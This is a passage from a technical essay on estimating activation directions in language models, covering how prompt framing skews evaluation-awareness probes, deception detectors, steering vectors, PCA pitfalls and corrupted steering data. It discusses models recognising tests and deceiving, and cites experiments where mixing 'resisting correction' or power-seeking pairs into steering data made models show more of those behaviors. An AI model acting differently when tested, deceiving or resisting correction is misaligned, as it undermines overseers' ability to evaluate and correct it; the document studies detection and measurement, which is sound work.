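Directions from the same framing pair, estimated on disjoint halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees. A direction estimated from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full-data direction. Split-half agreement, which compares directions from two halves of the examples, would therefore have looked nearly perfect for each of 36 directions, even though they differed widely from one another.

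Noël attributes 27.3 percent of the variance in the directions to a part common to all framings, 39.9 percent to the evaluation text and 31.5 percent to the ordinary-use text. The average cosine of 0.3749 includes pairs of framings that share one of these texts. For pairs that share neither, the percentages imply a cosine of only about 0.27.

The framing also determined whether larger models looked more aware of being tested. Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts labeled as testing or deployment in the Situational Awareness Dataset, using the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models, with one evaluation text held fixed, this score's correlation with the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with the agent text, −0.02 with the production text and −0.82 with the private-chat text. Of all 36 framing pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 gave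 a negative one.

A correlation over four models is unreliable, but these trends were not just noise. When Noël refitted them on disjoint halves of the scoring prompts, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in two other model families, with positive correlations for 67 percent of the framing pairs in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo-2.

To find out what the scores depend on, Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variance of a score among the choices that went into measuring it. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the model accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance. The reliability of a comparison between models, with k framing pairs and n blocks of scoring prompts, is

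Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, σ²ₘᵢ measures how much they change with the scoring prompts, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. With one framing pair and one sample of prompts, reliability is 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. Because σ²ₘw is 13.4 times σ²ₘᵢ, unlimited scoring prompts would raise reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

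The 0.8 percent figure depends on the models and the framings. It comes from four small models, and the corresponding figure was 3.2 percent for Qwen3 and 13.1 percent for OLMo-2. Noël designed the framings rather than sampling them from published work. An agent in the middle of a job and a person in a private chat differ in more than whether anyone is grading, so some of the disagreement comes from real differences between the situations.

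The main pattern probably extends beyond small models and evaluation awareness. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception detectors on Gemma 2 9B, using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions followed by the same factual statements. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent. The instructions covered different kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, so these figures also combine the effects of wording and of differences in the concept.

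Different directions can still have similar effects when used for steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 behavior datasets and estimated steering vectors from the same examples in seven prompt formats. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 with one another, but no format clearly steered better than the rest. The prompt format therefore matters more for comparing detection scores between models than for average steering performance.

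### A content-free direction and two published results

Noël also found that the usual test prompts make high scores easy to get. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993.

Noël then randomly flipped the sign of each paired difference before averaging, which produced directions with no information about evaluation. Across four models and two possible prompt layouts, these directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. One model scored at least two standard deviations above its content-free directions under the first layout, and two others did so under the second, but none did so under both.

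Noël reanalyzed two studies. The published scores came from one of them, Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). The other was *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025). Both follow a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). In one of that method's pairs, a question asks whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and the two members end with the letters for "yes" and "no". The members therefore differ in whether a test is admitted or denied, not in whether the model is being tested.

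Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rose with model size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, after excluding the Qwen family as anomalous. Manek studied 11 models and found no steady trend in Qwen2.5 but a decline in Gemma 2, from an AUROC of 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek also reported that the best layer moved from late to early as models in these two families grew.

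The rising trend remained after Noël corrected for the advantage of picking the best layer, though the correlation with model size fell from 0.600 to 0.561. This was the only correction Noël could make, because the content-free control would have required running all 15 models again. The claim about the best layer failed when Noël resampled the contrastive examples, because the best layer typically moved across 26 percent of the network, and in one case across 83 percent. Noël also noticed that two released score files seem to have their layer and item axes swapped, and that the sign of a published trend depends on which orientation is right.

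Noël's experiment shows that framing can produce a correlation of either sign, but not that it explains why the two studies disagree. Noël concludes that it does because both studies' correlations fall within the range of the 36 framing pairs, but that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and so includes almost any correlation they could have reported. Both studies also describe a synthetic set of 203 question pairs, apparently the same one, so they probably applied the same wording to different models.

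### Token position and pooling

Noël compared 12 ways of processing the data, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include, whether to shorten prompts and how to encode line breaks. These details explained 27.5 percent of the variance in scores, more than any other single factor.

In these models an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so both members of a pair have identical activations until the text that distinguishes them. A framing should therefore come before the task, and the recorded position should come after the framing. One can record the activation at the last token or average activations over many tokens, which is called pooling. Pooling over the whole prompt includes the framing's own words, but this doesn't explain Noël's result, since the cosine between framings was 0.3520 with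 the last token alone.

For detection, the pooling rule usually matters less than the estimator. Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on three models. Using the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.7640, and the best rule, which pools over windows of text, gave 0.7799. For concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.04 to 0.11. Switching the estimator between the mean difference and the method of *Representation Engineering* changed AUROC by about 0.15.

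Token position can matter far more for steering. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared directions from four formatting tokens that end every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. Directions from the token that opens the assistant's header steered 74.5 percent of fears successfully, compared with 10.3 percent for the token that closes it. For moods, the closing token did better, with 99.0 percent compared with 72.5 percent. No fixed position suits every behavior, so the investigator should choose one by testing candidates on the direction's intended task with validation data.

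### A procedure

Noël's variance shares give a rough idea of how many framings to write. If the framings are a random sample of possible wordings, averaging directions over a evaluation texts crossed with b ordinary-use texts gives a direction whose cosine with the common part satisfies

cos² ≈ 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.399/a + 0.315/b)

The cosine is 0.53 for one text on each side, 0.73 for three, 0.83 for six and 0.89 for ten. Adding framings need not require more data, because sampling noise depends mainly on the total number of pairs. Six tasks in each of 36 combinations make 216 pairs, about as many as researchers commonly use with a single wording. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, which would count as a single framing pair if they all shared one wording.

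1. List every property that could produce the same labels, such as topic, length, format, answer letter and obedience to instructions. For each one, include examples in which it disagrees with the behavior label, and balance it across the classes.
2. Use the same task text in both members of a pair. If only unmatched sets are available, balance their topics and formats, and don't run PCA on arbitrarily matched differences.
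3. Write eight wordings for each side of the contrast. Fit the direction on all 36 combinations of six and six, with several tasks in each. Comparing models may take more: Noël's estimates range from about 9 framing pairs, under favorable assumptions, to 56 evaluation texts.
4. Hold out the remaining two wordings on each side, along with whole topics. The four combinations in which both wordings are new test whether the direction depends on phrasing. A random split of the examples can't test this, because the same wordings would appear in both parts.
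5. Choose the layer and token position without using the held-out wordings, and record the prompt layout, line breaks, truncation and pooling rule.
6. Train a word-count classifier on the test set. If it separates the classes almost perfectly, add counterexamples, such as ordinary requests in multiple-choice format, before interpreting any score.
7. Report the score for every combination of framings as well as the average.

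## Estimating the mean difference

Computing the mean difference takes one pass through the data and requires no tuning or matrix inversion. Varying the framings addresses errors in the design of the pairs. The remaining error is sampling error, the gap between the estimate δ̂ and its target δ, which has a short formula.

### Expected squared error

Suppose the positive and negative examples are independent samples of sizes n₊ and n₋, and both classes have covariance Σ. Averaging n independent activations divides their covariance by n, so the two class means have covariances Σ/n₊ and Σ/n₋. Subtracting one independent mean from the other adds these covariances. The expected squared length of a random vector with mean zero is the sum of its coordinate variances, which is the trace of its covariance matrix (written tr). Therefore

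E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

This result doesn't require normally distributed activations or uncorrelated coordinates. The smaller class contributes most of the error, so an estimate from 300 positive and 100 negative examples is no more accurate than one from 150 of each.

With pairs, δ̂ is the average of n independent differences D, whose covariance is Σ_D, so

E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = tr(Σ_D)/n

If the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.8 in every coordinate, tr(Σ_D) is 0.4 tr(Σ) instead of 2 tr(Σ), so 200 pairs give as accurate an estimate as 1,000 independent examples per class. In both formulas, n is the number of independent examples or pairs, so ten paraphrases of one question add less than ten to n.

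Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study a version of this problem. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random inputs. They hold the concept examples fixed and draw N random inputs with covariance Σ_z, so only the random inputs' mean varies and the total variance of the mean difference is tr(Σ_z)/N. Under further assumptions, they prove the same 1/N rate for penalized logistic regression and for classifiers trained with hinge loss. In experiments with image, tabular, text and image-text models, using 10 to 300 random inputs, the variance fell at roughly that rate.

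The theorem treats the concept set as fixed, so its variance omits the sampling error in the concept mean. If there are 50 concept examples and both groups have the same total variance, raising N from 50 to 300 cuts the theorem's variance by a factor of six, but cuts the variance that includes both groups' sampling error by only 42 percent. Reducing the rest requires more concept examples, and variability generally fell when Wenkmann and Garreau enlarged the concept sets.

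They recommend the mean difference because, on tabular data, it had the lowest variability for a given amount of computing time. This only modestly supports using it for behavior directions, where labeled pairs are usually scarcer than the computing time needed to fit a classifier. A vector's variance also depends on its length, so comparing estimators' variances doesn't directly compare their angular errors.

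A stable direction doesn't guarantee stable results either. Wenkmann and Garreau also computed the share of inputs for which a small step along the direction raises the model's score for a class. The variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs where the step has almost no effect, so a tiny change in the direction can flip the effect's sign. Averaging the share over several independent runs continued to reduce its variance.

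### From squared error to angle

Detection and removal use only the line along which δ̂ lies, so for them the useful measure is the cosine between δ̂ and δ. Write δ̂ = δ + e, where e is the sampling error. Then

cos² = (‖δ‖² + δᵀe)² / (‖δ‖² · (‖δ‖² + 2δᵀe + ‖e‖²))

In thousands of dimensions, e is usually almost perpendicular to δ, so δᵀe is small compared with ‖δ‖². Dropping it and replacing ‖e‖² by its expected value gives

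cos² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + error)

In the running example, cos² is 25/(25 + 20.48) = 0.55, so the cosine is 0.74 and the angle is 42 degrees. The approximation is good here because the dropped term δᵀe has a standard deviation of only 0.35 and, for normally distributed noise, the squared error has a standard deviation of only 0.45. When the noise is equal in all directions, the formula reduces to ℓ/(ℓ + γ), where ℓ is the signal strength and γ is the dimension ratio.

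Solving for n gives the number of pairs needed for a target cosine c:

n ≈ (tr(Σ_D)/‖δ‖²) · c²/(1 − c²)

The running example needs about 700 pairs for a cosine of 0.90, about 1,500 for 0.95 and about 8,100 for 0.99. High cosines require many more pairs because, when the cosine is near 1, halving the angle takes about four times as many.

An investigator can estimate the cosine from the same data. On average, ‖δ̂‖² exceeds ‖δ‖² by exactly the expected squared error, so subtracting an estimate of that error gives

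estimated cos² = 1 − tr(Σ̂_D) / (n‖δ̂‖²)

The trace is the sum of the coordinate variances, which 200 pairs can estimate well even though they can't determine the full covariance matrix. A value near or below zero means that noise alone could account for the length of δ̂. The estimate covers only sampling error, so a direction from a single framing can score 0.99 and still be far from the behavior's direction.

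### Effective dimension

These formulas depend on the total variance tr(Σ_D) and not directly on d. The two are equal in the running example only because every coordinate has variance 1. Blanchard, Fermanian and Marienwald (2024), in *Estimation of multiple mean vectors in high dimension*, use a measure of effective dimension that connects them:

effective dimension = tr(Σ)/λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This equals d when all directions have the same variance, and it approaches 1 when a single direction accounts for almost all of it. Applied to the paired differences, it gives an expected squared error of λ₁ times the effective dimension, divided by n.

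Suppose that in the running example only 100 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.05. The total variance, which here equals the effective dimension, falls from 4,096 to 300. With 200 pairs the cosine rises from 0.74 to 0.97, and about 110 pairs are enough for 0.95.

Concentrating the variance helps only if it lowers the total. If ten directions had variance 409.6 each and the rest had none, the total would still be 4,096 and the expected squared error with 200 pairs would still be 20.48. But the error would be much less predictable from one sample to the next. Another measure of effective dimension, the participation ratio, describes this:

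PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the participation ratio (PR) as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. For normally distributed noise, the squared error has a relative standard deviation of √(2/PR), which is 2 percent in the running example and 45 percent with ten noisy directions. If δ lies partly along those ten directions, the dropped term δᵀe also becomes larger, and the cosine formula is less reliable.

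Researchers often compute the participation ratio from ordinary activations. Planning the number of pairs requires the total variance of D from a pilot sample, because pairing may cancel much of the variation in the activations.

### Convergence on 36 behavior datasets

Braun measured how quickly the mean difference converges as pairs are added, using 36 behavior datasets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. In the running example, the mean difference would have a cosine with the true direction of only 0.62 with 100 pairs and 0.69 with 150.

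But the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the two vectors share some of their sampling error. Write T for tr(Σ_D) and m for the size of the subset. If no pair appears twice in a subset, then

cos² ≈ (‖δ‖² + T/500) / (‖δ‖² + T/m)

The term T/500 in the numerator is the shared error. Even if δ were zero, this formula would give cosines of 0.45 at 100 pairs and 0.55 at 150. The shared error inflates the cosine less when there is a real signal. An observed cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87 with the true δ, and 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93.

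A ratio of ‖δ‖²/T = 0.041 fits both of Braun's thresholds. It gives an observed cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs and 0.92 at 100. This agrees with the theory, although two thresholds are a weak test. At this ratio, a true cosine of 0.95 takes about 225 pairs, not 150, so Braun's default of 250 is only slightly more than enough for most of his datasets.

The same ratio in the running example is 0.0061, nearly seven times smaller. Assuming equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions is therefore pessimistic for these datasets. Their pairs are short multiple-choice questions that differ only in the answer, so the ratio may well be lower for free-form text.

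Braun and colleagues report that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary so much that they obscure differences between prompt formats. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a cosine of about 0.38 between directions from two independent sets of 15 pairs at a ratio of 0.041. They also report cosines above 0.99 between repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples, whereas the formula gives 0.89 for two independent sets of 200. Overlap between draws probably explains part of this gap. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 500 are for evaluation, so two draws of 500 from the remainder would be identical.

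### Directional agreement and steering success

Some datasets converge faster because their paired differences point in more similar directions. Braun measures this directional agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences D and their mean. If the differences have similar lengths, the agreement with the true mean is approximately

a = ‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_D))

This contains the same ratio as the sample-size formula, so the agreement determines how many pairs are needed:

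| Directional agreement a | Pairs for a cosine of 0.90 | Pairs for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (running example) | 700 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 920 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 28 |

A few hundred pairs give a good estimate even when agreement is only 0.2, which means that a typical difference is 78 degrees from the mean. Each difference should be compared with the mean difference of the other pairs. Otherwise its own noise counts as agreement, and 250 differences of pure noise would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with their mean.

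Directional agreement also predicts how well steering works. In the six most steerable datasets that Braun and colleagues tested, most differences aligned well with the steering vector, while in the six least steerable ones they were widely scattered or perpendicular to it. Across all 36 datasets in the study, higher agreement correlated with larger steering effects and with fewer test questions on which steering moved the model away from the intended answer. Such questions made up 3 to 50 percent of the test questions, depending on the dataset.

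Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extend this result to six models from three families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They divide the squared length of the mean difference by the summed variance of the two classes, tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋). For two independent sets of equal size, this ratio determines the cosine at a given n. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly, and its rank correlation was slightly higher than the ratio's in all six models. The ratio's correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

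Vector length could partly explain these correlations. Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the change in the model's answer per multiple of the steering vector, without rescaling the vectors to a common length, so a longer vector tends to have a larger effect. It also has a larger variance ratio. On the personality datasets, however, the full ratio was a better predictor than its numerator or denominator alone in all but one model, so length alone is unlikely to explain the correlations. Length also affects the share of reversed questions less than it affects the size of the steering effect.

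Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the ratio predicts steering because it measures how well the mean difference recovers the true behavior direction. Their evidence is a simulation with a known direction, in which the ratio and the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.91. But every simulated dataset had 400 pairs, and when the number of pairs is fixed, the cosine formula already implies that the cosine rises with the ratio. The simulation is a good check of the formula, but it is little evidence of why steering fails in real models.

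Some behaviors in Braun's experiments are probably hard to steer mainly because δ itself summarizes them poorly. Sampling error is probably a smaller cause, since at his default of 250 pairs, the vector estimated from a dataset that just meets his convergence threshold already has a cosine of about 0.95 with δ. The variance of D also includes real differences between questions in how a behavior shifts activations, and adding pairs doesn't remove those differences from the test questions. Sampling error may still matter for the least steerable datasets, which also converged most slowly. Estimating those vectors again from several times as many pairs would separate the two explanations, because only sampling error would shrink.

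### Shrinkage

Shrinkage reduces the error of a noisy estimate by pulling it toward some fixed point. The best-known example, the James–Stein estimator, pulls it toward zero. For noise of variance 1 in every coordinate, it is

δ̂_JS = (1 − (d − 2)/(n‖δ̂‖²)) · δ̂

In the running example, the factor in parentheses is 0.55, and the expected squared error drops from 20.5 to about 11.3. But multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so the cosine is still 0.74. The only effect is weaker steering, which a researcher could also get by lowering the steering strength.

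Pulling δ̂ toward another concept's vector can bring its direction closer to that of the true mean difference. Blanchard and colleagues analyze this approach for estimating many means together. Their estimator is a weighted average of the sample means, with more weight on means that are close to the target and accurately estimated. The James–Stein estimator pulls toward the origin instead of another mean.

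Suppose a second behavior has a vector t that is known accurately, has length 5 like δ, and has a cosine of 0.8 with it. The squared distance between t and δ is then 10. To minimize the squared error, the weight on t should be

w = error / (error + ‖t − δ‖²) = 20.48/30.48 = 0.67

The combined vector (1 − w)δ̂ + wt has a cosine of 0.87 with δ, higher than either δ̂ (0.74) or t (0.80). Reaching the same accuracy with the mean difference alone would take about 490 pairs instead of 200.

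If the cosine between t and δ were only 0.2, the same rule would give t a weight of 0.34. The squared error would still fall, from 20.5 to 13.5, but the estimate's cosine with δ would also fall, from 0.74 to 0.73. Choosing the weight that minimizes squared error may therefore make the direction slightly less accurate.

In practice, we also have to estimate the distance between the vectors. One of the methods Blanchard and colleagues propose first tests which means are close enough to use. They prove that as the effective dimension grows, their methods approach the performance possible when the close means are known in advance, because squared distances then fluctuate less relative to their size.

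Their real data are blood-cell measurements from several patients, so the benefit for behavior directions is a prediction. Borrowing seems most promising between related versions of one behavior, such as refusals in different topic areas. Borrowing from a different behavior has a drawback that may not be visible from the cosine alone. For example, a deception direction pulled toward a general "false statement" direction could have less sampling error but distinguish lies from honest mistakes less well.

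### Outliers and mislabeled pairs

The mean weights every pair equally, so an unusually long difference can noticeably change its direction. A typical D in the running example has length 64 and contributes a vector of length 0.32 to the average of 200. One difference ten times as long, pointing in an unrelated direction, contributes a vector of length 3.2 and lowers the cosine from 0.74 to 0.67. Braun's datasets don't seem to contain such extremes, since the lengths of their differences have roughly bell-shaped distributions with a slight skew. Data scraped or generated with less control may contain more such extremes.

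Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted the data for six behaviors in three models. They replaced or altered up to 40 percent of the 800 training pairs for each behavior. Steering mostly tolerated corruption of 10 to 20 percent of the pairs.

The effect of corruption depended strongly on its kind, for reasons that follow from the formula for the mean. If a fraction ε of the pairs consists of random text with no average difference, the target becomes (1 − ε)δ. If a fraction ε has its labels swapped, the target becomes (1 − 2ε)δ. The target keeps its direction in both cases as long as ε is below one half, though a shorter target is harder to estimate. In the experiments, random text and swapped labels shortened the vector much more than they changed its direction. Anderson and colleagues point out that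 retuning the steering strength would undo most of the damage.

Pairs from another behavior do turn the vector, because the target becomes (1 − ε)δ + εδ′, where δ′ is the other behavior's mean difference. For example, the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67 in one model. If the two vectors had equal lengths, replacing 30 percent of the coordination pairs with pairs for resisting correction would turn the coordination vector by 24 degrees and shorten it by 45 percent. In many of the experiments, steering with a vector from such a mixture also made the model show more of the injected behavior.

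Robust estimators of the mean are designed to limit the influence of corrupted examples. The most successful one in these tests, the Lee–Valiant estimator, uses the ordinary mean to locate the center of the data, reduces the weight of distant points and averages again. It made almost no difference on clean data. When up to 30 percent of the data was corrupted with random text, it matched the uncorrupted results. It also recovered most of the loss from swapped labels and worked well when the injected behavior pointed in roughly the opposite direction.

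The estimator was less reliable when the injected behavior resembled the intended one. With wealth-seeking as the target and power-seeking injected, it treated wealth-seeking examples as outliers, and its estimate was closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary mean was. Most of the other robust methods, including a median-of-means estimator, gave nearly the same result as the ordinary mean.

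The theory behind many robust estimators requires far more examples than dimensions, which these datasets don't have. But Anderson and colleagues saw similar results with about 8,000 training pairs, so scarce data can't be the only problem. They suspect that activations are too far from the normal distributions these methods assume. They also found that computing a robust mean for each class separately usually worked better than computing one for the paired differences.

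The ordinary mean is a reasonable default for pairs that someone has checked. The Lee–Valiant estimate takes little extra compute to calculate, and a large angle between the two is a good reason to read the pairs with the lowest weights before deciding which estimate to use.

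## Principal components of paired differences

Unlike the mean difference, PCA on paired differences doesn't require knowing which member of each pair shows the behavior. In its simplest form, the first component is the unit vector u that maximizes the average of (uᵀD)² over the paired differences D. Swapping the members of a pair changes D to −D, which leaves the square unchanged. But squaring also keeps variation that would cancel in the mean difference, so the first component can capture something other than the behavior.

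### Three procedures with one name

Statisticians disagree about whether PCA includes subtracting the mean. Prothero, Hannig and Marron describe it as splitting data into modes of variation about their mean. El Hanchi, Erdogdu and Maddison (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of PCA*, define it from the average of XXᵀ, with no subtraction. For paired differences with mean δ and covariance Σ_D, this gives three procedures:

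| Procedure | Matrix it analyzes |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean of D, then run PCA (centered) | Σ_D |
| Singular value decomposition of D as it stands (uncentered) | Σ_D + δδᵀ |
| Flip the order within some pairs, then run centered PCA | about Σ_D + (1 − s̄²)δδᵀ |

Here s̄ is the average of the signs, +1 for a pair left alone and −1 for a flipped one. If about half the pairs are flipped, s̄ is near zero and the third procedure gives almost the same result as the second.

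*Representation Engineering* uses a recipe of the third kind, but its flips aren't random. For functions such as honesty, it multiplies the i-th difference by (−1)ⁱ, so the signs alternate. For concepts such as truthfulness, it pairs unlabeled examples at random, which scrambles the order. Alternating the signs is slightly safer than flipping them at random when there are few pairs. With five pairs, centering removes 4 percent of the δδᵀ term if the signs alternate and 20 percent on average if they are random. One time in 16, all five random signs agree and centering removes the whole term. With 200 pairs, the average loss from random flips is only 0.5 percent.

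The names in software and papers are a poor guide to which procedure someone ran. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering library, offers "Center PCA" and "Diff PCA". The first subtracts each pair's midpoint and analyzes the two resulting vectors, D/2 and −D/2. These average to zero, so centering them has no effect and the result matches uncentered PCA on the differences. "Diff PCA" passes the differences directly to PCA, and a standard PCA routine would then subtract their mean, so only "Center PCA" is sure to keep δ.

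Two papers also use the name "RepE" (representation engineering) for different calculations. Im and Li use it for the first principal component of the paired differences. Xenos and colleagues subtract the average negative activation from every positive activation and take the top singular vector. Their method uses no pairs and analyzes Σ₊ + δδᵀ, where Σ₊ is the covariance of the positive class. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses centered PCA. It stacks the differences for each prompt and centers them before extracting components.

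### What centering deletes

Without the term δδᵀ, the matrix contains no information about the average effect of the behavior. In the running example, Σ_D is the identity matrix, so the centered differences have the same variance in every direction. The first centered component is then a random direction, whose cosine with δ is typically 0.016.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes this problem in repeng, an open-source library for making steering vectors. One natural way to get a vector for a concept is to hold the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and vary the negative prompt over a list of baseline words. The positive activation is then constant, so all the variation in D comes from the negatives. The library's centered PCA returned a direction whose cosine with the first component of the negatives alone was 1.000 at every layer. Its split-half agreement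 was between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. The post covers only pairs with a fixed positive prompt.

Centered PCA can still find a behavior whose strength varies from pair to pair. Suppose the shift in the running example averages 5 along δ but has a standard deviation of 3 across pairs. Centering removes the average but leaves an extra variance of 9 along δ, which is enough for centered PCA to reach a cosine of 0.48 with δ from 200 pairs. If the standard deviation were 2, centered PCA would not find δ. The mean difference has a cosine of 0.74 with δ in both cases.

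Leaving the mean in doesn't guarantee that the first component is δ either. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper about trading signals, gives the exact conditions. Applied to paired differences, they are that

- δ is an eigenvector of Σ_D, so that variation along δ is uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it, and
- ‖δ‖² plus the variance along δ exceeds the variance along every perpendicular direction.

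When the first condition fails, the first component lies between δ and the direction of the nuisance variation. Suppose the running example also has nuisance variation with variance 20 along a line at 60 degrees to δ. With unlimited pairs, the mean difference still converges to δ, but the first uncentered component is 25 degrees away from δ.

### The price of ignoring the order

With equal noise in all directions, both conditions hold and uncentered PCA has the same target as the mean difference. Its sampling error is larger. When n and d are both large, the first component satisfies

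cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

where γ = d/n is the dimension ratio and ℓ is the signal strength. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives this formula for a signal whose size varies randomly between examples. The theorems of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, cover a fixed signal like the one here.

For the mean difference, cos² = 1/(1 + γ/ℓ). The first component's cos² is this value multiplied by 1 − γ/ℓ², a reduction that comes from not using the order within pairs. The factor reaches zero at ℓ = √γ (4.53 in the running example), and for any weaker signal the first component is unrelated to δ. The table shows results for 200 pairs at different signal strengths.

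| Signal strength ℓ | Cosine, mean difference | Cosine, uncentered PCA | Pairs that PCA puts in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 5% |
| 25 (running example) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01% |

Like the mean, the first component is a weighted sum of the differences, but PCA computes the weights from the data, using the leading eigenvector of the n × n matrix of inner products DᵢᵀDⱼ. If every pair is subtracted in the same order, each off-diagonal entry is ℓ plus noise with a standard deviation of about √d, or 25 ± 64 in the running example. Reversing a pair changes the sign of its difference, and so of the off-diagonal entries in its row and column. Its weight changes sign too, so the weighted sum stays the same.

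The signal gives this table an eigenvalue of ℓn. Random matrix theory implies that the noise hides the signal completely if ℓn is below √d·√n, that is, if ℓ < √γ. When ℓ is 25, the weights have the right sign for almost every pair, so PCA nearly averages the correctly ordered differences. When ℓ is 5, a third of the differences enter the sum with the wrong sign.

Away from the threshold, PCA needs only modestly more pairs than the mean difference. To reach a cosine of c, it needs 1 + 1/(ℓc²) times as many. For a cosine of 0.9, that is 31 percent more at ℓ = 4 and 5 percent more at ℓ = 25. The threshold is d/ℓ² pairs, or 256 pairs at ℓ = 4.

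A better method without labels wouldn't avoid the threshold. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, study the same model, where each example is plus or minus a fixed vector, plus noise. They calculate the lowest error any method could achieve in classifying a new example. Simple averaging is optimal when all the signs are known, but when none are known, even the best method fails below the same threshold as PCA. Knowing the signs hardly matters when the signal is very strong. *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model* (2018) shows that, where the aim is to recover every label exactly, classifying a new example is about as hard with no labels as with all of them.

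On typical behavior datasets, the unequal spread of variance across dimensions is probably a much bigger problem for PCA than the threshold. Braun's datasets fit a ratio of ‖δ‖² to total variance of about 0.041. If that variance were spread equally over 4,096 dimensions, ℓ would be about 168, and PCA would lose almost nothing by ignoring the order.

### Nuisance directions

In the running example with arbitrarily matched pairs, topic is a nuisance direction with eigenvalue 41, compared with 26 for δ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorems imply that each leading component aligns with a different one of these directions when their strengths differ. With 200 pairs, the first component has a cosine of 0.81 with the nuisance direction and close to 0 with δ, while the second has a cosine of 0.73 with δ. The mean difference barely changes, and its cosine with δ is still 0.74.

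Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the nuisance direction has the larger eigenvalue in the population as well as in the sample. The second component would work here, but choosing it requires a way to tell which component corresponds to the behavior.

A weaker nuisance can also do damage. El Hanchi and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the error of PCA depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. In the case of one component, the typical angle by which it leans toward another eigenvector, in radians, is roughly

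√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

if variation along the two directions is independent. With a nuisance variance of 20, the eigenvalues are 26 and 21, so δ is the first component in the population. But with 200 pairs, the estimate typically leans about 19 degrees toward the nuisance direction. The mean difference leans about 4 degrees.

The multiple-choice pairs that Panickssery and colleagues introduced may contain this kind of nuisance. Let a be the difference between activations at the letter A and at the letter B. If the answer showing the behavior is "A" in half the pairs, then D is δ + a in one half and δ − a in the other, plus noise. Balancing the letters this way cancels a in the mean, but the second moment still contains aaᵀ as well as δδᵀ. If a is perpendicular to δ and longer, the first principal component points along a, the letter difference, with or without centering. This could happen,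 since the letter always separated their activations.

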